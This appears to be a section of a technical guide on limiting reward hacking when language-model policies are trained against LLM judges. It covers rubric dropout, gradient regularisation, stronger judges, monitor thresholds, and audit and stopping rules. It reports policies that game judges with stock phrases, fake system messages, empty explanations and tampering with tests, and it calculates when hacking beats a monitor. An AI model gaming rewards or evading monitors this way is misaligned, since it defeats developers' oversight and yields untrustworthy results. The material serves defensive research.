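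Their gold judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Suppose a run scores 256 responses per step, or 5,120 every 20 steps. At 20 times the price, checking 200 responses with the gold judge every 20 steps adds 78% to the cost of judging, and checking 1,000 adds almost 400%. The smaller check is less precise. If scores from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3 between responses, the change between two checks has a standard error of 0.03 with 200 responses and 0.013 with 1,000. With 200 responses, the drop of about 3 points on medical questions would be hard to distinguish from chance, but the drop on science questions would be obvious.

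A gold judge can also be wrong, as the experiment with reasoning judges in the previous section showed, so someone still needs to read a sample of responses.

### Rubric Dropout

The mitigations below each have some experimental support, but only with policies of up to 8 billion parameters.

Rubric Dropout makes a rubric harder to exploit by scoring only some of its criteria at each training step. Yang and colleagues randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria and always kept at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns no credit for it when that criterion is removed.

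The table shows the gold judge's scores, in percent, with no dropout and with 50% dropout. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
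| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late score with dropout, so stopping at the peak works better than dropout alone. Dropout helps most when the developer can't check the gold score often enough to find the peak.

Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once. The exception was 50% dropout with the 4B policy on medical questions, where two runs gave late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Some of the smaller gains could therefore be chance, but the 7-point improvement for the 8B policy on science questions is more convincing.

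The method adds no judge calls if the judge already assesses all criteria in one call. On the medical questions, removing about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and so did POW3R, a different method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ most.

Overlapping criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording once before training, then removes each group as a unit. Grouping raised late gold scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons. It would suit rubrics like those of Fu and colleagues, which can contain the same requirement in several wordings.

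### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

The usual way to restrain a policy is a KL penalty, the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from a reference model. It limits reward hacking but also useful learning.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalise large gradients. The size of the gradient measures how strongly the expected reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. A large gradient can mean that the policy is moving towards a narrow peak in the reward, such as an odd piece of formatting that happens to earn a high score. The penalty steers training towards regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward.

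They tested it on school mathematics with a weak judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. These are the policies' true accuracies, in percent:

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Program that checks the answer, no restraint | 52.1 | 72.9 |

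Without gradient regularisation or a KL penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to give correct answers. Gradient regularisation prevented this and did better than the KL penalty, but a program that checks the answer was still better than any use of the judge. The results for the 0.5B policy are averages over three runs.

The method adds little computing time. In one experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The main burden is implementing it and choosing the strength of the penalty.

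The largest policy in the tests had 3 billion parameters, and training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a wrong response if many similar responses also earn rewards. This might happen with a judge that rewards self-praise in almost any wording.

Logging the size of the gradient is useful even without the penalty, because it rose when hacking began in the run with the small policy. A rise is a reason to inspect responses, but it doesn't prove hacking.

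### Stronger and retrained judges

Replacing the judge addresses the cause of the problem, but a larger or newer judge doesn't necessarily have a low false positive rate. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. xVerify-0.5B-I, a much smaller judge trained to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

Retraining has mixed results too. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge rejected almost all trivial responses, but the fine-tuned judge discussed above became easier to exploit. A developer should therefore repeat the whole audit after retraining, including patterns not in the new training examples. Retraining also needs labelled examples, while a stronger judge usually costs more per response.

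A more capable judge can still be worth the money. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared four judges that were about equally accurate on examples collected before training. The more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the policy solved 19.4% of programming problems by the end of training, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

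### Monitors and their thresholds

In these experiments, the judge monitored responses for reward hacking rather than assessing their quality, and the training code penalised or removed the responses it flagged. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and each setting had ten runs. In the main task, the policy could tamper with the tests to earn the reward for solving a programming problem.

Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. An artificial monitor that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy could learn nothing from them. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges scoring the same responses, so swapping in a second judge late in a run is weak protection.

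A short calculation shows what a penalty has to achieve. Let R be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty, s the share of problems the policy can solve, r the share of hacks the monitor flags, and a the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake. An honest attempt earns sR − aP on average, and a hack earns R − rP. Honesty pays better when:

P × (r − a) > R × (1 − s)

Suppose R and P are equal, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts. Even with this fairly accurate monitor, hacking has a higher expected reward than honest attempts if the policy can solve fewer than 20% of the problems.

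This also suggests why easier problems help. All ten unmonitored runs on the hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' results on hard and easy prompts, although the task and the kind of exploit differed.

Each judge needs its own threshold, because a 6 out of 10 may be a strong warning from one judge and an ordinary score from another. Wong and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a threshold at which the monitor would flag no more than about 5% of honest responses. Judges that give whole-number scores can't always match a target rate exactly. The Qwen3 235B judge flagged 2.1% at one threshold and 3.5% at another.

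Lower thresholds flagged more responses and suppressed hacking better, so Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms. But with monitors that read the policy's internal activations, strong penalties could ruin training. In one such setting, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and given double weight, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. For these monitors, they recommend removing flagged responses instead of penalising them, though removal had no benefit with LLM judges.

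The lessons worked better on two other tasks. On medical questions where patients suggested a diagnosis, a lower threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge cut the rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions by 23.2 percentage points, with no loss of performance. On biographies, the same changes cut the rate of invented facts by 86.2 points, while the simple version had no effect. Wong and colleagues caution that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

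### A worked decision

Suppose an audit of a policy and judge gives the results below. Training uses 256 responses per step, and the judge accepts 22% of the starting policy's responses. The first three rows use rounded figures based on patterns that Lyu and colleagues measured with one judge, though not all in the same run, and the last row is invented.

| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure |
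|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an "advanced" method proved the answer correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| "Correct", followed by an empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.5 |
| The single word "True" | 0 in 4,000 | 98% | Below 0.2 |

The first row needs fixing first. "True" has the highest FPR, but the policy hardly ever writes it. In the experiments, the number of steps before exploitation began was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, and the fitted formula gives about step 83 for the first row.

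The empty explanation should come second, even though its exposure is slightly lower than the fake message's. The judge accepts the empty explanation 90% of the time, and it could replace the first pattern later. The judge accepts the fake message only a little more often than an average response (30% against 22%), so the message has little advantage. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs with a blocked pattern, a fake message in a similar position never spread.

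A general rule is better than blocking one phrase, which may help for only 10 or 20 steps. For these mathematics problems, the code could reject any response without a boxed final answer before it calls the judge. That would catch all four patterns, but the policy might then learn to put a phrase the judge accepts in the box, so the developer should repeat the audit with boxed versions of the patterns.

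No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs, but those runs lasted only 300 steps. The same formula predicts that exploitation would start at about step 575 for a pattern with an exposure of 0.5, so a longer run needs a lower exposure limit.

The following rules are a reasonable start for watching a judge during training. The first uses Lyu and colleagues' definition of exploitation. The others are judgements based on the evidence above and have not been tested as stopping rules.

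| Reading | Action |
|---|---|
| One pattern's share of wrong but accepted responses is at least 5 points above its starting level at two checks in a row | Stop the run |
| The gold judge's score is below its best value by more than two standard errors at two checks in a row, while the training judge's score is still rising | Stop and return to the checkpoint with the best gold score |
| The parse-failure rate doubles and stays there | Pause and find the cause |
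| Median length halves or doubles, or most responses reach the limit | Pause and read 50 responses |
| Both judges' scores suddenly rise much faster | Pause and read 50 responses, since the policy may have found a trick that works on both |

The developer should choose these limits before the run, when they can't use a rising reward as a reason to continue. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, so the developer should check for known patterns about every 10 steps early on. These checks take little compute when code can recognise the pattern and the problems have known answers.

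Once training has stopped, it is risky to repair the judge and continue from the latest checkpoint, because the policy has already changed. If the empty explanation has grown from 0.6% to 10% of responses, its exposure has risen from 1.4 to 23, and would still be 2.6 even with a judge that accepts it only 10% of the time. Training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the pattern began to spread, with a new audit of that checkpoint and the repaired judge.
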